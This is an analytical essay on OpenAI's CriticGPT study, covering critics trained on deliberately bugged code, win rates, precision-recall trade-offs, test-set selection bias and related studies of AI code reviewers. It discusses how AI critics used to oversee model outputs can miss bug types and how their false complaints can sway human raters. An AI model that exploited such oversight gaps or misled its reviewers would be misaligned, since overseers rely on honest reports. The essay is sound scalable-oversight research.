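The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the next three produces 8, so there are 28 to choose from in the last step.

The length modifier sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. If a critique with two highlights has a reward model score of 1.0 and one with five has a score of 0.7, the software picks the shorter critique when the modifier is 0. With a modifier of 0.2, it picks the longer one, which totals 1.7 (0.7 + 1.0) to the shorter one's 1.4 (1.0 + 0.4). A critique with many weak complaints can still lose if its reward model score is low enough.

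McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, at which CriticGPT's critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights. ChatGPT's critiques averaged four to seven at the same settings. Developers can therefore choose how many comments they want without retraining the critic, but more comments bring more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off on natural bugs. Unless they say otherwise, they use "CriticGPT" to mean the trained critic with this search, at the setting that averages four highlights.

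The search generally increased the share of inserted bugs caught for both ChatGPT and CriticGPT. A comparison between CriticGPT and plain ChatGPT therefore combines the effects of the critic's training and the search. These effects aren't entirely separate, since the search relies on a reward model that learned from critiques of tampered programs.

### Results on inserted bugs

To test the critic, OpenAI held back some of the tampered programs as a set called Human Inserted Bugs. It also had contractors, from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers, review programs and write their own critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. The median critique took around 50 minutes. Contractors could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time, usually because it was broken or wasn't in English.

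ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did, and CriticGPT caught the most. Raters also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. They didn't know who had written each critique, and nobody rated their own. McAleese and colleagues calculated these preferences from the overall scores and counted a tie as half a win.

The preference result partly depends on the number of bugs caught. The raters could see a description of the inserted bug, so they were likely to give a low score to a critique that missed it, even if its other comments were useful.

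McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to see why the contractors did so much worse. They mention three causes, the most important first: contractors made fewer comments, they often lacked specialised knowledge such as how a certain Python library works, and some of the inserted bugs were hard to find. The researchers think some people could surely beat the models, but consider these contractors representative of the people rating ChatGPT's code at the time.

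ChatGPT beat the contractors on this test without any of the critic training, so much of the models' advantage over people must come from the underlying model and a suitable prompt. The training on tampered programs can explain only CriticGPT's further improvement over ChatGPT.

The comparison between ChatGPT and CriticGPT may slightly favour CriticGPT. The test programs came from the same procedure as the training programs, so contractors probably checked many of the bugs against ChatGPT and kept ones it had missed at least once. They checked others against an early CriticGPT, but never against the finished version. This may not matter much, because a single miss was enough to keep a bug. CriticGPT's larger advantage is that it had trained on bugs of the same kind.

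The study included another version of ChatGPT, with less training and a training setup closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT beat this version on inserted bugs even without the search, so the search can't account for the whole gain.

These results measure only how many bugs the critics caught. McAleese and colleagues also compared false alarms and found that the models' critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than the contractors' did. CriticGPT had substantially fewer of these than ChatGPT, but its rate was still high.

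## CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT made unprompted

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT's mistakes, using a set of programs they call Human Detected Bugs. ChatGPT wrote these programs while trying to answer requests correctly, and a person had already found a bug in each one. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in about 63% of comparisons, and to human contractors' critiques just as often. CriticGPT therefore helps with natural bugs that people notice. The test is much weaker evidence about bugs that people overlook, because people had found every known bug in the set.

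### Where the bugs came from

McAleese and colleagues took programming tasks from the human ratings used to train ChatGPT. They chose tasks where the rater had given ChatGPT's answer a low score, pointed out a clear problem and described the bug well. Nobody altered the code, so these bugs are natural, but the set includes only bugs that a rater noticed and explained well.

Raters would miss many bugs, which would then be left out of the test set. For example, the function that should open only files inside "/safedir" checks only how the path starts. A rater might try one file from that directory and one from somewhere else, see the function behave correctly both times, and give it a high score. The flaw appears only with a symbolic link or a directory such as "/safedir_old", so a rater who didn't think of these cases would miss the bug.

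Selecting for good descriptions probably favours simple bugs too. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that complex bugs in real software can spread across many lines and be hard to locate or explain, and that they haven't studied such cases.

### How raters compared the critiques

Each rater saw the original description of the bug and four critiques of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what wrote the critiques. Raters answered the same questions as for tampered programs, on the same 1-to-7 scales. For comprehensiveness, 1 meant that the critique missed clear and severe problems, 4 meant that the rater was unsure, and 7 meant that the critique mentioned all such problems.

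Contractors wrote some of the critiques alone and some with CriticGPT. In these human-machine teams, the contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments.

McAleese and colleagues turned the scores into preferences between pairs of critiques. A critique that got a 5 for overall quality won whether the other got a 3 or a 4. They used this method because raters are more consistent when comparing critiques of one program than when using the scale across different programs. But a win rate shows only how often raters preferred a critique, not how much better they thought it was. Ties count as half a win, so a win rate of 63% could come from 63 wins and 37 losses, or from 40 wins, 46 ties and 14 losses.

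### Three win rates, two of them 63%

The paper reports three win rates on natural bugs, each with a 69% confidence interval, which extends about one standard error on either side of the estimate. Most studies use 95% intervals, which are about 1.93 times as wide if the errors follow a normal distribution. The last column shows the intervals converted to 95%.

| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
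| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT over people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% | 58.4–67.2% |
| People with CriticGPT over people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% | 55.8–65.0% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% | 56.7–68.7% |

All three intervals stay above 50% after the conversion, so each lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the leads is less certain, and CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT could be as small as 57 to 43 or as large as 69 to 31.

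Two easily confused results both round to 63%. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. According to OpenAI's announcement, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. OpenAI attributes the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT partly to CriticGPT making fewer nitpicks and hallucinating fewer problems. That can't explain the preference over human critiques, because those had fewer of both than CriticGPT's.

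The announcement says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", meaning that another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60% of comparisons. A news report, heise online's *CriticGPT*, misstated this as people performing 60 percent better. A 60% win rate doesn't imply that assisted people found 60% more bugs or wrote critiques that were 60% better.

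The comparison with ChatGPT matters most for judging the effect of CriticGPT's special training, because both models started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. The comparison with people shows whether CriticGPT would be useful to OpenAI's raters, which it could be even if that training had contributed nothing.

### Comprehensive critiques

An overall preference can depend on many things, including style, but raters also judged comprehensiveness separately. On natural bugs, they judged CriticGPT's critiques comprehensive more often than ChatGPT's. People wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it, but these were no more comprehensive than the critiques CriticGPT wrote alone.

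The way contractors used the pre-filled critiques may explain this. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, but less often added a new one. A team that mainly deletes comments can remove false complaints, but it won't catch many problems the critic missed.

The paper shows these results in charts and gives few exact figures. One chart compares five versions of the models, including ChatGPT and CriticGPT with and without the search procedure. Its scale for the share of natural-bug critiques that raters judged comprehensive runs from 45% to 70%, so even the best version fell short in about 30% or more of its critiques.

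The same chart shows the share of inserted bugs that each version caught, on a scale marked at 70% and 80%. The chart doesn't show that the models did worse on natural bugs, because the two scales measure different things. If a program has two serious bugs and only one has a description, a critique that mentions only the described bug has caught that bug but isn't comprehensive.

Raters answered the question about the known bug when they compared critiques of these programs, but the paper reports only comprehensiveness and preferences, not how often each critic caught the bug. A catch rate for these natural bugs would have allowed a more direct comparison.

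The share of comprehensive critiques is a rough guide to the catch rate. If raters considered the known bug clear and severe, they should have marked down any critique that missed it, so the catch rate would be at least as high as that share. But some of these bugs were fairly minor, and a critique could miss a minor bug and still count as comprehensive.

Comprehensiveness can also look too high, because raters may not notice a problem that all four critiques and the description leave out.

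### Nitpicks and hallucinated bugs

As with inserted bugs, people working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, ChatGPT produced the most, and CriticGPT was in between. The human-machine teams produced more than people alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone, which fits with contractors deleting some of the bad comments and leaving others in. OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinated problems sometimes led its raters to make mistakes.

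CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" function mixes good and bad comments. GPT-4 wrote the program for a task from an earlier study of insecure code. CriticGPT correctly objected to the path check. It then complained that the function opens files only for reading, although the task never asked for other kinds of access, and warned that the error messages could reveal sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say that it overstated the severity of these other issues. A rater would have to read all the comments to find the one that matters.

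Part of the difference in hallucination rates between people and models comes from the length of their critiques. Raters mark whether a critique contains at least one fake problem, so longer critiques have more chances to include one. Suppose every comment has a 15% chance of being false, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 28% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five comments has a 56% chance. Contractors made fewer comments than the models, so fewer of their critiques would have contained a hallucinated bug even if their individual comments had been no more accurate.

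Raters can also mistake an obscure but real bug for a hallucinated one. This mistake is most likely to lower the ratings of critiques that find bugs other people have missed, even though critics are meant to find such bugs.

### Finding more bugs and inventing more

Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more false complaints. McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off on natural bugs at each of the search procedure's four settings, comparing how comprehensive the critiques were and how well they avoided nitpicks and hallucinations.

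When CriticGPT writes longer critiques, it catches more problems but also makes more false complaints. Moving along this tradeoff curve doesn't make the critic better or worse overall. A better critic would have a higher curve, with fewer false complaints for the same coverage.

By this standard, the different versions compared as follows:

- **CriticGPT without the search** was much more accurate than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive. McAleese and colleagues think the training had made it more cautious, and that it also suffered from having less training than ChatGPT.
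- **CriticGPT with the search** was more comprehensive. At the usual setting, it beat ChatGPT on both measures.
- **ChatGPT with the same search and reward model** also became more comprehensive, but no setting made it as accurate as CriticGPT could be.
- **People working with CriticGPT** did better than any setting of a model alone. For a given level of comprehensiveness, they made fewer false complaints.

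Compared with standard ChatGPT, the critic training mostly reduced false complaints on natural bugs. The search then covered more problems but lost some of that accuracy. Raters may therefore have preferred CriticGPT, which had a 62.7% win rate over ChatGPT, as much for leaving out bad comments as for finding extra bugs.

The human-machine teams' better trade-off didn't give them a higher win rate. They won 60.4% of comparisons against unassisted people, slightly below CriticGPT's 62.8%, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. Perhaps the raters cared less about a few extra false complaints than we would expect from the trade-off curve, or the contractors deleted some useful comments along with the bad ones.

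McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting, training a model on each set and comparing the results, which was too expensive. For a later code reviewer, OpenAI decided that precision matters more than recall for usability.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) shows how misleading a single point on the curve can be. Dong tested AI reviewers on short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. A function counted as buggy if it passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set. The bugs were natural, but Dong didn't train any reviewers, so the experiment measures detection and not transfer.

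The reviewers labelled each complaint as either serious enough to block the code or advisory. Dong compared the standard reviewer with a stronger model from the same company as the model that wrote the code. Each reviewer read every function eight times, and a function counted as flagged if the reviewer flagged it at least once.

| What counts as a flag | Standard reviewer: buggy code flagged | Standard reviewer: correct code flagged | Stronger model: buggy code flagged | Stronger model: correct code flagged |
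| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking complaints only | 30.0% | 16.0% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Any complaint | 34.5% | 19.3% | 59.1% | 34.0% |

If only blocking complaints count, the stronger model seems nearly useless at finding bugs. If every complaint counts, it finds far more than the standard reviewer, but it also flags a third of the correct functions. The stronger model evidently noticed many problems that it didn't consider serious enough to block the code. (It also used different sampling settings, so the comparison isn't purely between models.)

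CriticGPT's trade-off curve partly avoids this difficulty by showing several settings, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate. Dong could calculate one from 150 correct functions.

### The bugs that nobody caught

McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs in Human Detected Bugs were easier for people to find than the inserted ones. When people wrote critiques without help, raters judged more of the critiques comprehensive if the program came from Human Detected Bugs. Inserted bugs also had higher severity ratings.

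The comparison covers only ChatGPT bugs that a person had already caught, whereas contractors were supposed to keep only inserted bugs that a critic had missed at least once. Because the two sets were selected in nearly opposite ways, the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT's bugs are generally easier or less severe than inserted ones.

Testing a critic only on bugs that people found could greatly inflate its score. Suppose ChatGPT makes 100 bugs, people find 40 of them, and a critic catches 80% of those 40 and 30% of the other 60. Its score would be 80%, although it catches only 50 of the 100 bugs.

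| | Bugs | Critic catches | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People found | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| People missed | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All natural bugs | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A test set built from the 40 bugs that people found would put this critic's recall at 80%, but its true recall is 50%. The test would also leave out the critic's most valuable finds, the 18 bugs it caught that people had overlooked.

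Such a test could even rank two critics in the wrong order. A second critic that catches 60% of both groups would score 60% on the test, much lower than the first critic. But it would catch 60 of the 100 bugs instead of 50, including 36 of the bugs that people missed, twice as many as the first critic.

Estimating the total number of bugs from the overlap between people's findings and the critic's gives too low a figure when the same bugs are easy for both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population, by marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked. The method assumes that the critic is equally likely to catch a bug whether or not people caught it. In the example, the critic caught 32 of the 40 bugs that people had found, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all bugs, its 50 catches would imply a total of about 63, but the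 real total is 100.

How much this selection affects CriticGPT's results depends on whether people and critics miss the same bugs. Their misses probably overlap partly, since some bugs are hard to find. CriticGPT also learned from bugs that people thought of and from people's ratings, which could make it better at finding the kinds of bugs people notice. But people sometimes miss a bug because they don't know a particular Python library, and a language model may know that library well. If CriticGPT's misses were independent of people's, the selection wouldn't bias its recall.

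The selection doesn't obviously favour CriticGPT over ChatGPT, because both reviewed the same programs. But it does limit the conclusion, because CriticGPT's lead might be larger or smaller on bugs that people overlook, and the 62.7% win rate doesn't show which.

The way researchers choose natural bugs can produce low recall as well as high recall. On the functions that failed hidden tests, Dong's standard reviewer caught 10.7% of the bugs in one reading and 30.0% in eight. These bugs counted whether or not anyone had noticed them, but an earlier set of tests had already missed them, so the selection favoured difficult bugs. Many also depended on behaviour that the task description left unclear. Two AI raters judged that this applied to 44 of the 57 bugs that none of the first three groups of reviewers caught. A reviewer could hardly have known that the hidden tests would reject such code.

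### Why CriticGPT's lead over people shrank

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time on natural bugs (Human Detected Bugs). Human critics did better on the natural bugs, which would lower CriticGPT's win rate even if its own critiques were just as good. The lower win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that what CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs failed to transfer to natural ones.

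A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a rater prefers whichever critique catches the known bug and calls it a tie if both or neither do. With ties counted as half a win, the critic's win rate is:

```
50% + (critic's catch rate − people's catch rate) / 2
```

The catch rates in this table are invented, but they produce win rates close to the real ones.

| | Critic catches | People catch | Critic's win rate |
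| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted bugs | 84% | 20% | 82% |
| Natural bugs, if people do better | 84% | 58% | 63% |
| Natural bugs, if the critic does worse | 46% | 20% | 63% |

The critic's win rate can fall to 63% on natural bugs because people catch more of them than of inserted bugs, even if the critic catches the same share of both. It can also fall to 63% because the critic catches far fewer natural bugs while people do no better than on inserted bugs. The win rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, and both could contribute.

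Real raters consider more than the known bug. When a person and the critic both catch it, the rater has to choose between their critiques on other grounds, such as how many false complaints each makes. People make fewer, which would further reduce the critic's lead on bugs that people find easy to catch.

ChatGPT's results are a useful check, because it had no critic training that could fail to transfer. McAleese and colleagues summarise preferences with Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. It gives each critic a score *R*, and predicts how often raters will prefer critic A to critic B from the difference:

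```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to people's 62.8% of the time and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. Both win rates correspond to a lead of about 90 Elo points, so people and ChatGPT should have nearly the same score, and raters should prefer each about half the time. This estimate could be off by several percentage points because the two win rates are uncertain, but it is still far from ChatGPT's clear lead over people on inserted bugs.

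Like CriticGPT, ChatGPT lost much of its advantage over people when the test moved from inserted bugs to natural ones. Failed transfer can't explain ChatGPT's loss, because it wasn't trained on inserted bugs. People may have done better on the natural bugs, or those bugs may be harder for both models. ChatGPT wrote these programs, and a model may have trouble seeing a mistake that it was inclined to make. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint and could miss some of the same mistakes. Either way, much of the fall in CriticGPT's win rate over people probably has little to do with what it learned from inserted bugs.

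CriticGPT kept a clear lead over ChatGPT on bugs that nobody had inserted, with a win rate of 62.7%. This is better evidence about training than a comparison with people, because it doesn't depend on how well people do. But CriticGPT used the search and ChatGPT didn't, and the standard ChatGPT had also received much more training, so the win rate combines the effects of several differences.

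## Whether the tampered training data caused the improvement

McAleese and colleagues made several other comparisons that help separate these effects. The most closely matched one shows that OpenAI's critic training as a whole improved performance on natural bugs. It's less clear that the inserted bugs themselves caused the improvement, because OpenAI never trained a critic on natural bugs with descriptions as good as the contractors'.

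### CriticGPT and production ChatGPT

The standard ChatGPT in the study was the production version, which had much more training than CriticGPT. Both models received the same prompt, which the researchers had adjusted by hand until ChatGPT followed the critique format well. The prompt therefore probably didn't favour CriticGPT.

McAleese and colleagues give greater caution and less compute as the two reasons for CriticGPT's lower coverage of natural bugs without the search. If the critic training made CriticGPT too cautious, the training reduced its coverage, but if CriticGPT only had less compute, its lower coverage is not evidence against training on inserted bugs.

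Compute probably did matter, because production ChatGPT did better on both inserted and natural bugs than the version of ChatGPT with less training.

Production ChatGPT couldn't match CriticGPT's precision even with the same search and reward model, so the search doesn't explain the difference. ChatGPT also had more training, so the critic training probably made CriticGPT more precise. Part of the difference may be due to length, since ChatGPT's critiques were longer at every setting.

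### A ChatGPT with similar training

OpenAI trained the second version of ChatGPT and its reward model on a subset of the usual ChatGPT data, for about as long as CriticGPT and with similar settings. The researchers kept the checkpoint that caught the most inserted bugs in a validation set.

On natural bugs that people had already noticed, CriticGPT without the search beat the ChatGPT version on both recall (how comprehensive raters found the critiques) and precision (how well the critiques avoided nitpicks and hallucinated bugs). This is a real improvement, because writing more or fewer comments can't by itself raise both. The way the researchers chose the ChatGPT version should also have favoured its recall, at least on inserted bugs.

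The paper's strongest evidence for transfer is that CriticGPT, which was trained mostly on inserted bugs, did better on natural bugs than a model with the same starting point and a similar amount of training. McAleese and colleagues conclude that their data produces a better code critic than ordinary ChatGPT data does, even for natural bugs.

But CriticGPT's training differed from this ChatGPT's in more than the inserted bugs. CriticGPT also practiced writing critiques and learned from people's ratings of them, which could have taught it to leave out nitpicks and explain problems clearly, whatever bugs the programs contained. This might explain much of its higher precision, though it's a less obvious explanation for its higher recall.

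*RXSynth* shows that a gain on real bugs can be misleading. In its experiments, models saw two versions of a Java method, one with a bug and one with the bug repaired, and had to identify which was which. Small models trained on artificial bugs did well on real bugs they hadn't seen. But repairs usually add code, and a rule based only on length got 84.7% of pairs right, more than the small models did. On the 36 pairs where the repair didn't make the method longer, two of these models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, did about as well as guessing. Every pair contained a bug, so the test couldn't measure false alarms on correct code.

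CriticGPT can't rely on a shortcut this simple, because it has to describe the bug. Still, its lead over the similarly trained ChatGPT doesn't show which part of the critic training helped.

### Critics trained without tampered programs

OpenAI also trained critics without tampered programs, using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics practised writing critiques and learned from people's ratings, but did much worse than CriticGPT on both inserted and natural bugs. Practice and ratings alone evidently weren't enough to match CriticGPT.

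GPT-4 scored these critics by answering the same questions that human raters answered about the other critics. GPT-4 may miss the same bugs as critics built from it, or accept a convincing but false complaint. These problems would affect both kinds of critic, so they probably don't explain a large difference. But McAleese and colleagues give no figures for the difference, and no human checked the result.

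The harder problem is that removing the tampered programs also left raters without descriptions of known bugs or contractors' critiques to compare with the models'. Many of the remaining programs had no serious bug. The critics may also have had less data, because more than half the answers in the paper's length statistics were tampered. The paper doesn't say whether OpenAI added unmodified programs to make up the difference.

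McAleese and colleagues suspect that the missing descriptions were to blame. Raters agreed less often without them, which would have produced a worse reward model. A full test would vary the origin of the bugs and the presence of descriptions separately:

| | Raters had descriptions | Raters had no descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted bugs | CriticGPT's tampered programs | No critic |
| Natural bugs | No critic | Critics trained on unmodified code |

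OpenAI's two kinds of critic differ in both respects, so the result doesn't show that inserted bugs are better for training than natural bugs with equally good descriptions. OpenAI had some natural bugs with such descriptions in Human Detected Bugs, but it used them for testing. A separate training set collected in the same way would have allowed this comparison.

*OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a similar result for critics that check a model's actions in graphical interfaces, such as clicks. One critic trained on 50,000 artificial errors and another on 50,000 actions that GPT had labelled as wrong, each with 50,000 correct actions. The critic trained on artificial errors did better. The one trained on GPT's labels did worse than the baseline, apparently because many of those labels were unreliable. The amount of data can't explain the difference, but either the origin of the errors or the quality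 of the labels could, since both changed together again.

### Bugs the critic learned to omit

For most of the project, the researchers judged critics mainly by how many inserted bugs they caught. Because this measure influenced which methods they kept, it could have made the critics better at catching inserted bugs than natural ones, regardless of the training data. To see whether progress on inserted bugs carried over to natural ones, they plotted each model's catch rate on inserted bugs against the share of its natural-bug critiques that raters judged comprehensive.

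Without the search, CriticGPT compared more favorably with ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs, though they don't list these types. They roughly estimate that to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much compute in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They give no such estimate for natural bugs.

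The likely cause is that the critic earned little reward for reporting types of bug that rarely appeared in its training programs. *Reward Blindness* (2026) proves a related result about models that write database queries. If a type of error doesn't affect the average reward, training has no systematic tendency to make it more or less common, unless the error is correlated with something that does affect the reward. This exception applies to comments about rare bugs, because they are more often false and raters mark down false complaints. Training can therefore teach a critic to stop making these comments.

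The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every program has exactly one bug, of type A or type B. Of 100 inserted bugs, 90 are type A and 10 are type B, while of 100 natural bugs, 70 are type A and 30 are type B. Before training, the critic catches 60% of the bugs of each type. It also falsely reports each type in 10% of the programs that don't have it. The critic gains a point for each correct report and loses a point for each false one.

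Type B reports lose points overall on the inserted bugs, so the critic learns to stop making those reports. Suppose it also gets better at finding type A bugs and now catches 80% of them, with the same rate of false reports.

| | 100 inserted bugs | 100 natural bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reports of type B before training | 6 | 18 |
| False reports of type B before training | 9 | 7 |
| Points from type B reports | −3 | +11 |
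| All bugs caught before training | 60 | 60 |
| All bugs caught after training | 72 | 56 |
| All false reports before training | 10 | 10 |
| All false reports after training | 1 | 3 |

The critic now catches more inserted bugs but fewer natural ones, and it makes fewer false reports on both. CriticGPT without the search shows a similar pattern compared with production ChatGPT. CriticGPT's actual training was less clear-cut, because the reward model scored whole critiques and raters sometimes recognised bugs that nobody had described.

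Training on every type of error might not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles step by step. Some models were trained only on correct solutions. Others were also trained on solutions with inserted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step.

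The researchers designed the inserted errors to match the models' own. For multiplication, they took 100 solutions with natural errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each. At least 95% of the natural errors exactly matched an artificial one.

They then tested the models trained with inserted errors on natural errors, which were steps that the other models had got wrong. A program could check each step. These are three of the results:

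| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The training transferred to some natural errors, since models without it didn't correct their mistakes at all. But it improved final answers in multiplication by less than 5%. In Sudoku, it improved them by roughly 10% for two of the three models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues didn't count how often the models "corrected" steps that were already right.

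They attribute the drop to context, since inserted errors appeared at random steps, while a model's own errors depend on the problem it is solving. Even when a model recognised a mistake, it often repeated the same wrong step. CriticGPT might have similar difficulty with ChatGPT's bugs. But the result is only suggestive for code critics, because the models were much smaller than GPT-4 and were checking their own work on arithmetic and puzzles.

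### How the search recovered some coverage

The search made CriticGPT more comprehensive on natural bugs, so the critic could evidently find some of the problems it had been leaving out.

The reward model may also undervalue comments about rare bugs, because it was trained on the same ratings. The search's length modifier partly compensates by rewarding each extra highlight. In the invented example, the 15 reports of type B on inserted bugs lose 3 points in total. With a bonus of 0.5 per report, they would gain 4.5 points instead, so the search would tend to keep them. This would restore the 9 false reports along with the 6 correct ones.

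### Making inserted bugs more natural

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation of their work. Choi and colleagues later used GPT-4o to sort bugs from several sources by type, all in solutions to the same tasks, and found systematic differences between the sources. Bugs in programs that people had edited were more often logic errors. The language model gpt-oss-20b tended to miss edge cases and break constraints, while a smaller Qwen model more often made mistakes with data types and library functions. Natural bugs therefore vary between models, and a critic trained on one model's bugs might miss types that are common in another model's code.

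McAleese and colleagues proposed training a model to do the tampering but didn't test this. Just asking a model to insert bugs may not be enough. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), plain instructions to insert bugs led to superficial one-line changes that were poor training material. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) comes closer to the proposal by training a model on developers' bug fixes in reverse, from the corrected code to the faulty version. In *BugPilot* (2025), Sonwane, White and colleagues instead collect bugs that coding agents introduce by accident.

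The experiment in *SPC* comes closest to testing the proposal on a critic, although the critic checks mathematical reasoning instead of code. A model learned to insert errors from pairs of correct and incorrect steps, and the critic then trained on errors it inserted. The tests used natural errors, which human annotators had marked in models' solutions, and an equal number of correct steps. After two rounds of training, the critic's average score on one test set, ProcessBench, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. Two other test sets have separate results for errors and correct steps:

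| Test set | Errors caught, before and after | Correct steps flagged, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K | 74.2%, 76.9% | 32.2%, 25.2% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0%, 52.8% | 54.1%, 31.8% |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, and on DeltaBench the critic caught fewer errors than before. The critic had already trained on natural errors with human labels, so these results show the effect of adding inserted errors. No critic received the same extra training on natural errors for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of error is better for training.

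The inserted errors also had to be difficult enough to detect. In one version of the second round, the inserting model fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on the resulting errors lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%.

### What OpenAI's comparisons support

| Comparison | Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CriticGPT without search and production ChatGPT | CriticGPT was more precise on natural bugs but could be less comprehensive | Critic training probably improved precision; less compute may explain the lower coverage |
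| CriticGPT without search and a ChatGPT with similar training | CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs | The critic training as a whole helped with natural bugs |
| CriticGPT and critics trained only on unmodified code | The other critics did much worse on both kinds of bug, according to GPT-4 | Tampered programs with descriptions were useful, but natural bugs with equally good descriptions might work as well |
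| CriticGPT without search on inserted and natural bugs | It gained more on inserted bugs, compared with ChatGPT, and omitted types that were rare among them | Transfer was incomplete |
| CriticGPT with and without search | The search generally improved results on both kinds of bug | CriticGPT could still find some of the bugs it had been omitting |

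## CriticGPT on answers rated flawless and on competition programs

A person had already found every known bug in Human Detected Bugs. McAleese and colleagues ran two other experiments without that restriction. In one, CriticGPT seemed to find many faults in ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. In the other, a critic did not significantly help contractors tell right from wrong solutions to competition problems.

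### Rereading flawless answers

The answers rated flawless came from ChatGPT's training data, and most of them weren't code. CriticGPT, without the search procedure, wrote one critique of each. Where the critique reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. These reviews exposed hundreds of errors. When answers rated flawless went to a second rater without a critique, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

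These errors are natural, but they still had to be ones that a person could recognise once a critique pointed them out.

The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT flagged. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported it as a share of all the data rated flawless, which would be a far more alarming result. The total yield also depends on how many answers CriticGPT flagged, which the paper doesn't give. The table shows the yield from 1,000 answers rated flawless at several hypothetical flagging rates.

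| Method | Answers people review | Ratings substantially lowered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second rater reads everything, no critiques | 1,000 | 60 |
| CriticGPT flags 10% | 100 | 24 |
| CriticGPT flags 25% | 250 | 60 |
| CriticGPT flags 50% | 500 | 120 |

A review with CriticGPT is four times as likely to lower an answer's rating as an ordinary second review, whatever share of answers CriticGPT flags. But if it flagged less than a quarter of them, ordinary second reviews of every answer would have lowered more ratings in total.

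The 24% is also a rough measure of precision for serious problems. Reviewers didn't confirm a serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, though some of those critiques may have correctly identified minor ones. There is no false-positive rate because nobody established which of the answers rated flawless really had no faults.

### Whether the critiques swayed the reviewers

CriticGPT may have flagged answers that really were worse than average, and its critiques may have shown reviewers faults they would have overlooked. Either would be a success. But reviewers may also have believed incorrect complaints, and those cases also count as successes in the comparison with 6%.

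False complaints could produce the whole difference without misleading raters very often. Suppose CriticGPT flagged answers at random and all its complaints were worthless. Raters would still give low ratings to the 6 of every 100 answers that they rate low without help. To reach 24, they would have to accept a false complaint about 18 of the other 94, or 19%. Assuming that every complaint was worthless is extreme, but 19% isn't an absurd rate, and OpenAI acknowledges that hallucinated problems sometimes misled its raters.

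An experiment on fact-checking shows how strong this effect can be. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Different groups judged the same sentences with different kinds of AI help, and trained fact-checkers had already settled the right answers. These results are for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident:

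| What the raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, the AI's reasoning and its verdict | 86% | about 43% |

(The 43% is estimated from the paper's regression coefficient.) Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, even though the instructions warned that it could be wrong. A critique is more like the last row than the middle one because it argues that something is a fault. OpenAI's contractors did this kind of work regularly and may have been harder to mislead, so the size of the effect could differ for them.

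A fairer control would give the answers that CriticGPT flagged to two randomly chosen groups of raters and show the critiques to only one group. If the group without critiques gave low ratings to 15% of the flagged answers, compared with 6% of flawless answers in general, that would show that CriticGPT picks out worse answers. Any further increase in the share of low ratings in the group with critiques would come from reading them.

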